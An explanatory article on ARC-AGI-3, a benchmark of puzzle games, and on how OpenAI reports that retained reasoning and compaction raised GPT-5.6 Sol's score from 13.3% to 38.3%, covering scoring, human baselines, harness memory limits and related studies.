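# How two API settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3

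## What did OpenAI report, and what does ARC-AGI-3 measure?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that test how quickly an AI model learns a task it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, designed the games and runs the official tests. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official test program, and 38.3% with two general-purpose settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves available on later ones, and compaction replaces a long record of play with a shorter version. With both settings on, the model also produced about a sixth as much output text. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe the experiment in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and add that OpenAI already uses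 both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex.

The post appeared in the middle of a year in which the best score on the benchmark rose from below 1% to 100%. Most of the dates below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

- 25 March 2026: ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3.
- 9 July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for its official results.
- 24 July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on those games, a record at the time according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).
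- 29 July 2026: OpenAI published its result of 38.3% on the public games.
- September 2026: ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it would report two kinds of score, with and without the memory features of a model's provider.
- 17 November 2026: ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

### The basic terms

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model the current screen, picks the chosen action out of the reply and passes it to the game. It also controls how much of the earlier play the model sees. ARC Prize's own minimal harness, referred to as the "official harness" in OpenAI's post, is now called the Standard harness.

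The harness communicates with the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model and receive its replies. In each turn, the model receives a game frame and returns an action. A game can last hundreds of turns.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill by the token. Most of the text in an ARC-AGI-3 game is grids of symbols, which OpenAI's software splits into roughly one token per character. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so each new frame adds thousands of tokens to the record of play. A long game exceeds the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time.

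Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol also write private reasoning, which the user does not normally see, to try out and check ideas before replying. The harness determines whether the model gets this reasoning back on the next turn. OpenAI attributes the low score largely to the loss of this reasoning. The official harness let GPT-5.6 Sol see a record of its past moves and brief notes, but discarded the reasoning behind them after every action.

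### What a game looks like

ARC-AGI-3 is the third benchmark in a series that began in 2019 with a paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Leading models can now solve most of these puzzles. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which made its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 more puzzling.

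The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why the benchmark's designers moved from puzzles to games. A static puzzle gives the player all the information at the start, while a game makes the player act to obtain it. The designers wanted to test this kind of exploration and three other abilities: modeling how an environment works, working out what to aim for, and planning how to reach the goal. When the benchmark came out, the best of the four leading models they tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

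At each turn the player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short sequence of such grids showing movement. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions bring no advantage. ARC Prize's *Actions* page lists the controls. Four commands correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, and a fifth has an effect that varies by game, such as rotating or attaching an object. The others are a click on any chosen cell, an undo, and a reset that restarts the level or the game. Each game uses only some of these. The player is told which ones, but not which of the thousands of cells respond to clicks.

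The player gets no rules or description of the goal and has to work out what counts as winning. The standard prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains only how to submit an action and what text carries over to the next turn. The model isn't told how ARC Prize will score it, and the game gives it only a text version of each frame and the number of the current level.

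*Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that writes a small program to describe each game as it plays, explains what a player has to discover in the fifth level of a game called ls20. The player carries a symbol to a goal, and the symbol has to match the goal in shape and colour. Touching a moving marker rotates the symbol, so the player has to meet the marker at the right moment and still have enough energy left to reach the goal. In another game, ar25, the player moves shapes and mirror axes until the shapes and their reflections together cover a set of targets. Reading these descriptions first would give a person a large head start, but neither human testers nor models get them. ARC Prize also uses four-character labels for the games to avoid giving hints.

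The designers excluded outside knowledge as far as they could. The games draw on basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful behaviour, and contain no letters, numerals or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the benchmark.

The design rules require at least six levels per game, and the public games have six to ten. The first level is a tutorial that a player can sometimes clear by luck. The designers calculated that random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, and the designers checked that a million steps of random play did not clear any of them. A model that clears only the first level may therefore have understood very little, and the scoring rules account for this.

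### Three sets of games

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. The public set has 25 games, which are open to everyone and show what the benchmark is like. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which has 55 unpublished games. These games are only semi-private because each test sends them to the model provider's servers, and they could leak even though ARC Prize requires providers not to retain the data. The fully private set has another 55 games, which ARC Prize keeps for its prize competition and shares with only a few trusted parties.

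OpenAI ran its comparison on the public set, so the right starting point is 13.3%, and the rise to 38.3% is a factor of 2.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC Prize's official list comes from different games, so comparing it with 38.3% mixes the effect of the settings with the effect of switching games.

ARC Prize has published contradictory statements about whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as intentionally easier for both humans and AI. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder and predicts that models will do better on the semi-private set. The July results for OpenAI's models mostly fit the paper's description. According to a table in *Schema* that collects ARC Prize's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 2.3% and 0.8%.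 GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model, scored close to zero on both.

The paper says that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress towards general intelligence and will never appear on the official leaderboard. Developers can study these games, tune a system to them and even replay human solutions, so a high score may not carry over to other tasks. This objection applies more to OpenAI's 38.3% as an absolute figure than to the difference between 13.3% and 38.3%, because the same model played the same games both times and could use whatever it already knew about them.

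### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It combines how many levels a model clears with how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as any command that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count, so a model can deliberate at any length without losing points. RHAE does not count tokens either, so the sixfold drop in output that OpenAI reported saves money and time but does not itself raise the score.

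The calculation begins with the single level. If h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the model took to clear it, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A level that the model does not clear scores 0. A model that matches the baseline gets 1, or 100%. One that needs twice as many actions gets 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many gets 0.01. The designers squared the ratio because a linear rule would give half the credit to a player who takes twice as long as a person. In the runs of ls20 in *Schema*, the full agent cleared the fifth level in 65 actions, while a version without its planning tool took 233. The slower run would earn about a thirteenth of the faster one's credit, as long as neither reaches the upper limit of 1.15.

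To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. The lowest score for a cleared level in official runs should therefore be one twenty-fifth, or 4%.

Next come the games. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so that the tutorial counts least. For a game with n levels, of which the model clears the first k, and with S₁ to Sₙ as the level scores, the game score is the smaller of two numbers:

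weighted average = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

cap = (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The cap stops a model from making up for levels it doesn't complete by playing the early ones very efficiently. The total score is the unweighted mean of the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. A model clears the first three levels in 10, 20 and 20 actions and then gets stuck.

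| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | not cleared | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not cleared | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 2.25 |

The game score is 2.25 / 15, or 15%. The model cleared 60% of the levels, but those levels carry the least weight, and it was slow on two of them. Clearing three of five levels caps the score at 6/15, or 40%, which doesn't affect this result. If the model had finished each of the three levels in 5 actions, each would have scored the maximum of 1.15. The weighted average would have been 46%, and the cap would have reduced it to 40%.

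The same example shows that a score can triple without the model clearing three times as many levels. If the model again clears only the first three levels, but takes 12 actions instead of 20 on the second and third, its score rises from 15% to about 30%. Clearing level 4 as well, even in 20 actions, would add almost 7 percentage points. The rise in RHAE from 13.3% to 38.3% could therefore come from using fewer actions, clearing more levels, or both. OpenAI gives the levels cleared for one game, where the improvement did include clearing more levels. No leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level of that game, and GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six with the two settings on.

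ARC Prize's publications differ on where the formula applies the limit of 1.15. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies it to the ratio h / a before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.15², or about 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The current scoring documentation squares the ratio first and then caps the level score at 1.15, as does *Schema*. The formula above follows this second version.

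The choice of formula can matter for a strong model. If a player clears the first four levels of the invented game far faster than the baseline and needs 20 actions for the fifth, the game score is 85% under the current documentation and would be 96.5% under the paper's formula. The choice matters less for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the extra credit can only offset slow play on other levels of the same game and can never lift a game score above the cap for the levels cleared.

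Until 14 April 2026, the limit on each level's score was 1.0, or 100%, and the baseline was the second-best human on that level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize had noticed that luck could decide the outcome, because in at least one level, an early choice that nobody could have known was wrong made the lowest number of actions unreachable. It had also seen players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall. The revised rules raised the limit to 1.15 and use a median player as the baseline. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The July 2026 results all use the revised rules.

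### Why humans score both 100% and 48%

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. Both figures can be correct, because the first is the share of games that humans can solve and the second is an average score.

The human data come from a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting for skill, to play candidate games in 90-minute sessions. Testers received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them cleared every level.

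"100%" means that for every game, some people solved it on first contact. A typical person may still be unable to solve most of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists plays and full solutions for each public game, which add up to 145 full solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

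A human score of 100% on the RHAE scale is based on a separate baseline for each level. ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the testers who cleared the level, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of testers is even. The baseline therefore describes a typical *successful* player on each level, and any one tester may not have matched it across a whole game. On the last levels, which are weighted most heavily, it can be based on very few people. If ARC Prize used only the listed plays, the baseline for the final level of bp35 is the higher of two players' action counts.

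An average over all testers has to come out lower. Those who got stuck score 0 on the levels they did not clear, and those are the levels with the most weight. Among those who did clear a level, somewhat fewer than half needed more actions than the baseline and lost credit through the square. OpenAI gives its 48% as an estimate from the gameplay logs and does not set out the calculation, but ARC Prize's list allows a rough check. Exactly ten people played each of five public games, and for these the list shows how far every one of them got. The cap on levels cleared, before any deduction for wasted actions, limits the average tester's score as follows:

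| Game | Testers who finished | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

These ceilings average 67%. Five games are a small sample, but an average score of about 48% looks reasonable after the penalty for slow play is deducted.

The 48% may understate what ordinary people can do. Across all the candidate games, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, against a 30-minute cutoff, so many testers must have stopped well before time ran out. The pay gave them some reason to stop, since a new, easier game was worth the same $5 as the one they were stuck on. ARC Prize removed the sessions of people who rushed through games with hardly any effort, but a tester who made an honest attempt and then moved on would still count.

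GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 13.3% is a little over a quarter of the average tester's estimated score, and the 38.3% it reached with both settings on is about four fifths. Even that higher score is far below the 100% defined by successful players.

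## What did the official test program let the model remember?

A language model does not remember earlier requests by itself, so in a long game it depends on what the harness sends it. In July 2026, the Standard harness sent the recent frames of the game and the model's own visible replies, but not the private reasoning behind those replies. It dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

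### One turn, step by step

1. The harness sends the model a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, together with the record of play and the latest frame.
2. The model writes private reasoning. At high reasoning effort, this can be much longer than the reply that follows.
3. The model writes its visible reply, which has to name an action and may contain other text. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* describes two accepted formats: free text that includes the name of an available action, or JSON, a structured data format, with exactly one action. A click also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63. If the JSON is invalid, the harness tries again.
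4. The harness passes the action to the game, which returns one or more new frames.
5. The harness adds the visible reply and the new frames to the record and discards the private reasoning.

*When the harness decides success* (2026), a paper on how harnesses manage a model's history, describes the same arrangement, in which a plain-text record keeps observations and visible replies but not the model's reasoning.

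The system prompt is five sentences long and the same for every model. It ends with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model could keep notes by writing them in its reply next to the action. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article by Alberto about the model's results, quotes an example from a game called lp85. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote "The horizontal tracks are independent" and explained that it could park one tile to the side and move another without disturbing the first. Then it gave its action, "ACTION6 48 37", which is a click on one cell. On its next turn, the model could reread this explanation but not any other ideas it had considered and rejected in private.

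The loss matters most for plans, because each reply carries out only one action. Suppose the model works out a ten-move route and submits the first move. On the next turn it sees the new frame and its old reply. If that reply contained only the action's name, the model has to work out the route again, possibly nine times before it arrives, and it may switch to a different route halfway. OpenAI saw signs of this in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, where the model spent a long time on each action, made little progress and wrote brief notes.

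The prompt does not mention that private reasoning disappears. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have had little reason to copy its thoughts into its replies.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model, made much more use of the same opportunity to take notes. ARC Prize published notes that the model wrote for itself in September 2026, in a shorthand it invented during play. In the game s5i5, it wrote a planned sequence as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" and listed the coordinates to click for each control. In wa30, it wrote down the turn, the player's position and the direction the player was facing. How much information a model lost in the Standard harness therefore depended partly on how much it wrote down, and ARC Prize considers that choice part of the test.

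### How much of a game fits into 175,000 characters?

Rolling truncation means dropping the oldest messages when the record gets too long. If the harness writes each of a frame's 4,096 cells as a single character, with no separators, the record has room for 42 complete frames (175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42.7).

The real number may be much lower. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the game returns its frames as JSON, with each cell as a whole number from 0 to 15. The documentation does not specify how the Standard harness turns these numbers into text for the model. If it keeps the JSON format, every cell also needs a comma and perhaps a space, and every row needs brackets:

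| How the harness writes a frame | Characters per frame | Complete frames that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One character per cell, no separators | 4,096 | 42 |
| JSON without spaces | at least 8,321 | 21 |
| JSON with a space after each comma | at least 12,416 | 14 |

The JSON figures assume every cell holds a single-digit number. Colours 10 to 15 take two digits and would reduce the number of frames further.

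The model's replies also take up room. With a 500-character reply on every turn, even the most compact format fits only 38 turns. If every action returns a five-frame animation, the same 175,000 characters cover about eight turns.

By the end of a level, a model may no longer see how the level began. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a person takes about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of the game vc33. A model that plays equally well can no longer see the first frames of that level when it finishes. A slower model can take up to 250 actions before ARC Prize stops it, and by then it sees at most the last 42, about a sixth of the total.

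As a game goes on, the tutorial level is the first part the model can no longer see. This is a serious loss in ARC-AGI-3 because later levels build on what earlier ones introduced. After 300 turns with one frame each, at least 86% of the frames are no longer visible to the model.

Truncation also limits the value of notes. As stated in the prompt, a note carries over to the next turn, but it disappears along with its message after about 40 turns at most. To keep a discovery for the whole game, the model has to copy it into a newer reply before the old one is dropped. This isn't in the prompt either.

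Even so, 175,000 characters is a long record compared with what ARC Prize's sample programs for developers keep. One of them, built for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, sends the model only the last two steps by default because the JSON grids fill the context window quickly. Another keeps ten messages.

A program can also drop old messages without losing what they contained. The Duck, a program by the company Tufa Labs, won first place in an early round of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. It continually removes its oldest messages, but it also stores the state of the game as variables in a running Python session, which remain available after the messages are gone. ARC Prize gave models in the Standard harness no tools, so they could keep notes only in their visible replies.

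Rolling truncation has drawbacks even while the important messages are still in the record. Once the record is full, it stays nearly full for the rest of the game, and OpenAI notes that models can perform slightly worse with a fuller context window. Every request also resends the whole record. Because the grids take about one token per character, 100 actions with a full record use roughly 17.5 million input tokens.

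### How did models score under these conditions?

All the leading models did badly on the semi-private games at first. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 with 0.1%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%.

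In a game with six levels, clearing only the first, the tutorial, at human speed earns 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8%. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, GPT-5.5's 0.43% would equal clearing the tutorial at human speed in five games and clearing no levels in the other 50. Opus 4.7's score would equal doing so in two games. Slow play earns less credit, so the models may have cleared more levels than this, but they cannot have got far.

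GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 9 July 2026 was 7.78%, according to ARC Prize. That is 18 times GPT-5.5's score and equal to about four perfect games out of 55. Alberto reports that it was the first leading model to complete a whole game in ARC Prize's verified tests, and that the evaluation at maximum reasoning effort cost close to $20,000. That is about twice the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's current testing policy. Under the same policy, ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run, not an average, so the 7.78% does not show how much the score would vary if the model played again.

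Stanford's AIMS Lab keeps a record, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, of five models' results on the 25 public games. The games have 183 levels in total, and 66 of them had not been reached by any of the five models.

### What went wrong in the games?

A low score doesn't show whether a model forgot what it had learned or never understood the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is the closest look at this question, using 160 replays of the two models on public games. ARC Prize first wrote a correct strategy for each game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it. ARC Prize then looked for patterns across games and models and had a person check the findings.

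The study identifies three kinds of failure. It did not test whether better memory would have prevented them, because it included no runs of the same models with their reasoning retained. But the step numbers in its examples provide some clues, since they show which earlier frames a model could have seen.

#### Noticing an effect without understanding the game

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but did not work out what the action was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one action rotated the container and had seen by step 6 that another applied the paint, but it never connected the two facts.

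Rolling truncation cannot explain why Opus 4.7 missed the connection at that point, because the two observations were only two steps apart and both were still in the record. The model's thoughts about the rotation were gone by step 6, which may have made the connection harder to see. But it could have drawn the same conclusion again from the frames, so this example points mostly to a failure in the model's reasoning.

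The game cn04 is harder to judge. Opus 4.7 found the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, but by step 60, 37 turns later, it was pursuing a false sign of progress in the top row of the screen. If the harness used the most compact text format, the successful move may still have been in view. If it used JSON, the move had dropped out of view well before step 60, and only a copied note could have preserved it.

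#### Mistaking the game for a familiar one

Both models explained new games by comparing them with old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player must match a symbol to a goal, as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. It then wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

A model can make such a mistake on the first frame, before it has anything to forget, so the original error comes from what it learned in training. Memory matters when the model fails to drop the idea. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A model that loses its reasoning after every action could easily behave like this, because it no longer has the arguments that led it to settle on reflection, but a replay would look the same if the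 model were simply bad at committing to an idea.

#### Clearing a level without learning from it

Sometimes a model won a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions even though it wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus 4.7 kept its mistaken belief about clicks and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

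The problem was that the model held a belief for too long, which forgetting explains poorly. The harness may have contributed in another way, because a model that writes down a conclusion but not its doubts later sees only the conclusion.

Opus 4.7's attempt at ar25 fits the memory explanation better. The model understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and cleared the first level. In the second level, at step 227, it discovered that it could also move the mirror axis, but then it began inventing rules about punching holes. The frames from step 4 had long been gone from the record by then, even in the most compact format, so the model could no longer check its new ideas against the level it had understood.

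### Were the models forgetful or confused?

ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models in terms of compression, the step from many observations to one short theory. Opus 4.7 confidently compressed its observations into a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, including correct ones, but did not settle on any.

According to ARC Prize, both models played in the same harness. If both lost their reasoning after every action, that loss alone cannot explain why one was too stubborn and the other too hesitant, so the models themselves must have differed. But the conditions may not have been equal. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as an open question whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features available to Claude.

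Another weakness of the evidence on GPT-5.5 is that it comes from a different run than the 0.43% score. The model did not return its reasoning in the normal test, which produced the score, so ARC Prize studied a separate run in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe its thinking more explicitly. If GPT-5.5 wrote those descriptions in its visible replies, it could reread them on later turns and so remember more than in the scored run. That would make it harder to blame the harness for the model's indecision in ar25.

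GPT-5.6 Sol failed at a later stage. ARC Prize's analysis, which Alberto quotes, found that Sol almost always worked out a game's basic mechanics but lost when a level required a long chain of inferences, because "the model can't compose what it's learned into a working plan." Discarding a model's reasoning would likely cause this kind of failure. The model can recognise a mechanic again from a few recent frames, but a long plan exists only in its reasoning until it writes the plan down. However, a model that was bad at long plans would also fail at this stage.

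When Sol's 7.8% score came out, Alberto favoured the memory explanation. He argued that Sol was already intelligent enough to solve the games if it could recall its plans, and that reaching 50% would depend on the harness, the program around the model. Later that month, ARC Prize's study of GPT-5.5 prompted OpenAI to read through some of Sol's attempts. OpenAI concluded that the harness caused much of Sol's confusion, and tested this by giving Sol its reasoning back.

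## What changes when a model keeps its reasoning between turns?

OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between actions by rebuilding the ARC-AGI-3 harness on its Responses API, which it recommends over the older Chat Completions API. The ideas, doubts and plans that the model wrote before one action were then still available when it chose the next. OpenAI reports that with this change Sol reasoned less before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Researchers who tested the same change on other models and tasks found effects ranging from a large benefit to a moderate loss.

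### How the Responses API returns the reasoning

With the Responses API, a turn works as follows:

1. The harness sends a frame. The model writes private reasoning and then a visible reply with its action.
2. OpenAI stores the whole response, including the reasoning, under an ID. The harness receives the visible reply and the ID.
3. The harness plays the action. It then sends the new frame together with the ID of the previous response.
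4. OpenAI's servers put the earlier frames, replies and reasoning back into the model's context, and the model continues from there.

OpenAI's documentation on reasoning models describes the `reasoning.context` setting, which controls how much of its reasoning the model gets back. `all_turns` returns all available reasoning from earlier turns, while `current_turn` returns only the reasoning from the turn in progress. The GPT-5.6 models use `all_turns` by default, so turning on retained reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol mostly meant passing the ID.

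The `all_turns` setting can only restore reasoning that the request has access to. If a harness builds each request from the visible replies alone, the model doesn't receive its old reasoning, even with `all_turns` and the newer API.

The Chat Completions API drops the model's reasoning after every call. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) compares the model to a detective who forgets the clues on leaving the room. The Responses API keeps the reasoning between calls but doesn't show it to the client.

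### What can developers see, and what do they pay for?

Developers never see the reasoning itself, only the number of tokens it took and, if they ask for it, a summary. Coffey and Mital give several reasons for hiding it. Raw reasoning can contain false statements or harmful content that the model would leave out of its final answer, and showing it could help OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also wants to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which works better if it does not have to train the model to make that reasoning presentable.

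If developers don't want OpenAI to store their conversations, the API sends them the reasoning in encrypted form, and they return it with the next request. They cannot read it, and only models in the same family can use it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can use each other's reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol cannot use reasoning from GPT-5.5.

OpenAI bills private reasoning as output tokens, although the developer never receives the text. A single response can contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. If a model works out the same idea on every turn, the developer pays for that reasoning each time.

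Keeping the history intact can also make the input cheaper through caching, which means the provider can reuse its earlier processing of any unchanged part of the prompt. Coffey and Mital report that in OpenAI's internal tests, the Responses API made 40–80% better use of the cache than Chat Completions.

### One hypothesis over three turns

Suppose a game shows a red block, a green block and two targets. The model moves the red block up one cell, and the green block moves down one. The green block may be mirroring the red one, or it may move down one cell after every action. The model's visible replies contain only the names of its actions.

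| Turn | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model thinks of both explanations. It sees that a move to the left would tell them apart, and moves left. | The model does the same. |
| 2 | The green block has moved right, so it is a mirror image and does not sink. The model plans a route that takes both blocks to their targets and makes the first move. | The model sees that it moved up and then left, but not why. It compares the frames, thinks of mirroring again, plans a route and makes the first move. |
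| 3 | The green block is where the mirror rule predicted. The model makes the second move of its route. | The rule and the route are gone. The model compares the frames, thinks of mirroring once more and plans a route, possibly a different one. |

The model can solve this game either way, because the frames still contain the evidence. Working out the rule again uses more tokens, but RHAE doesn't count tokens. The score drops only when the model gets the rule wrong on one of these attempts and wastes actions.

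A model that discards its reasoning has to find the right rule again on every turn, and small error rates add up over a long game. If it succeeds 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of getting the rule right on 50 turns in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A model that keeps its reasoning has to find the rule only once. But if it settles on the wrong rule, it keeps that too, while a model that starts afresh gets another chance on the next turn.

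### Was the problem lost information or unfamiliar conditions?

Discarding a model's earlier reasoning could hurt it in two ways. It removes useful information, which would handicap any player, and it may put the model in a situation its training did not prepare it for. OpenAI emphasises the second problem as well as the first because it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning kept. *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published two weeks after the ARC-AGI-3 post, adds that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 end to end with retained reasoning and compaction.

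The argument fits GPT-5.6 Sol better than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists retained reasoning across turns as a new feature of that model family. For earlier models such as GPT-5.5, the default is `current_turn`, which drops the reasoning from previous turns. A turn can include many tool calls, and the model keeps its reasoning between them. GPT-5.5 therefore usually had its earlier reasoning available during a long series of tool calls, but less often across separate messages, which is how the Standard harness presents a game.

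OpenAI observed that when Sol kept its reasoning, it needed less thought per move because it could build on its earlier understanding of the game, and it became much better at learning over time and following a coherent strategy. Both changes are what the invented game above would suggest, but OpenAI does not quantify either one. Its published figures, including the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, are for retained reasoning and compaction together.

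Either explanation would account for these changes. Any model loses its plans when the harness discards them, and a model that has learned to rely on its old reasoning would cope worse with the loss. Tests on models with different training can help tell the two explanations apart.

### How did Anthropic and Google handle earlier reasoning?

By mid-2026, Anthropic and Google also let models reuse reasoning that developers could not read. Anthropic's API returns "thinking blocks" that each contain an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, according to its *Thinking* page. Google attaches an encrypted "thought signature" to the model's reply, according to *Thought signatures*. Developers using either API send the encrypted text back with the next request.

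| Provider | How the reasoning comes back | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through the ID of a stored response, or as encrypted text | Kept by default for GPT-5.6, dropped by default for earlier models |
| Anthropic | As encrypted thinking blocks | Kept by default for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 and their successors, dropped for older models |
| Google | As encrypted thought signatures | Google recommends sending it back but does not require it |

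Anthropic charges for reasoning as output when the model writes it and as input on each later turn that includes it. Developers can save space by keeping the reasoning from only the last few turns, as Anthropic's *Context editing* describes, but removing old reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on.

The rules are stricter when a model calls tools. Gemini 3 returns an error if a developer leaves out the signatures from the current series of calls, and Anthropic requires the thinking blocks from the turn in progress. With ordinary text messages, Gemini accepts requests without the signatures, though Google warns that performance may degrade, and Anthropic lets developers leave out earlier thinking. A harness that exchanges plain text, as ARC Prize's does, can therefore drop a model's reasoning without triggering an error.

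Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives some indirect support for OpenAI's observation that Sol wrote less when it kept its reasoning. It describes a later API change. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, several new Claude models accept old thinking blocks only if the conversation before them is unchanged. This is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another without permission. Developers who need to edit the conversation can have the affected blocks removed, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens.

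### How much does keeping reasoning help on other tasks?

OpenAI had already measured a benefit in 2025 on TAUBench, a benchmark in which a model serves a simulated user over several turns. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better when it ran through the Responses API, and they attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning. This gain is small compared with the near-tripling on ARC-AGI-3.

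*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of a similar size with Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Keeping earlier reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3 reasoning models by about 2–5% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models use software tools correctly.

The largest comparison used the same benchmark. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight open models on tasks with two to eight turns. Five models attempted all 794 tasks and three attempted 200. Each model worked under three conditions:

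- It kept all its earlier reasoning.
- It lost the reasoning from every earlier turn.
- It lost the reasoning from the first 40% of turns.

The model's past actions, their results, and its reasoning within the current turn stayed in the record throughout. The researchers ran each condition three times, and BFCL's official checker graded the results without information about which condition produced them.

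Removing all earlier reasoning lowered one model's score by 51.3 percentage points, the largest drop, and raised another's by 3.9. Model size did not explain the difference, because the effects on the three models with 32 billion parameters differed by up to 51.5 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model version and that developers should measure it again after retraining.

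This supports OpenAI's view that the same harness can suit one model and badly handicap another. One model lost 51 points, which also makes a gain as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's seem less surprising. But the study did not test which training differences were responsible, and it included no OpenAI models.

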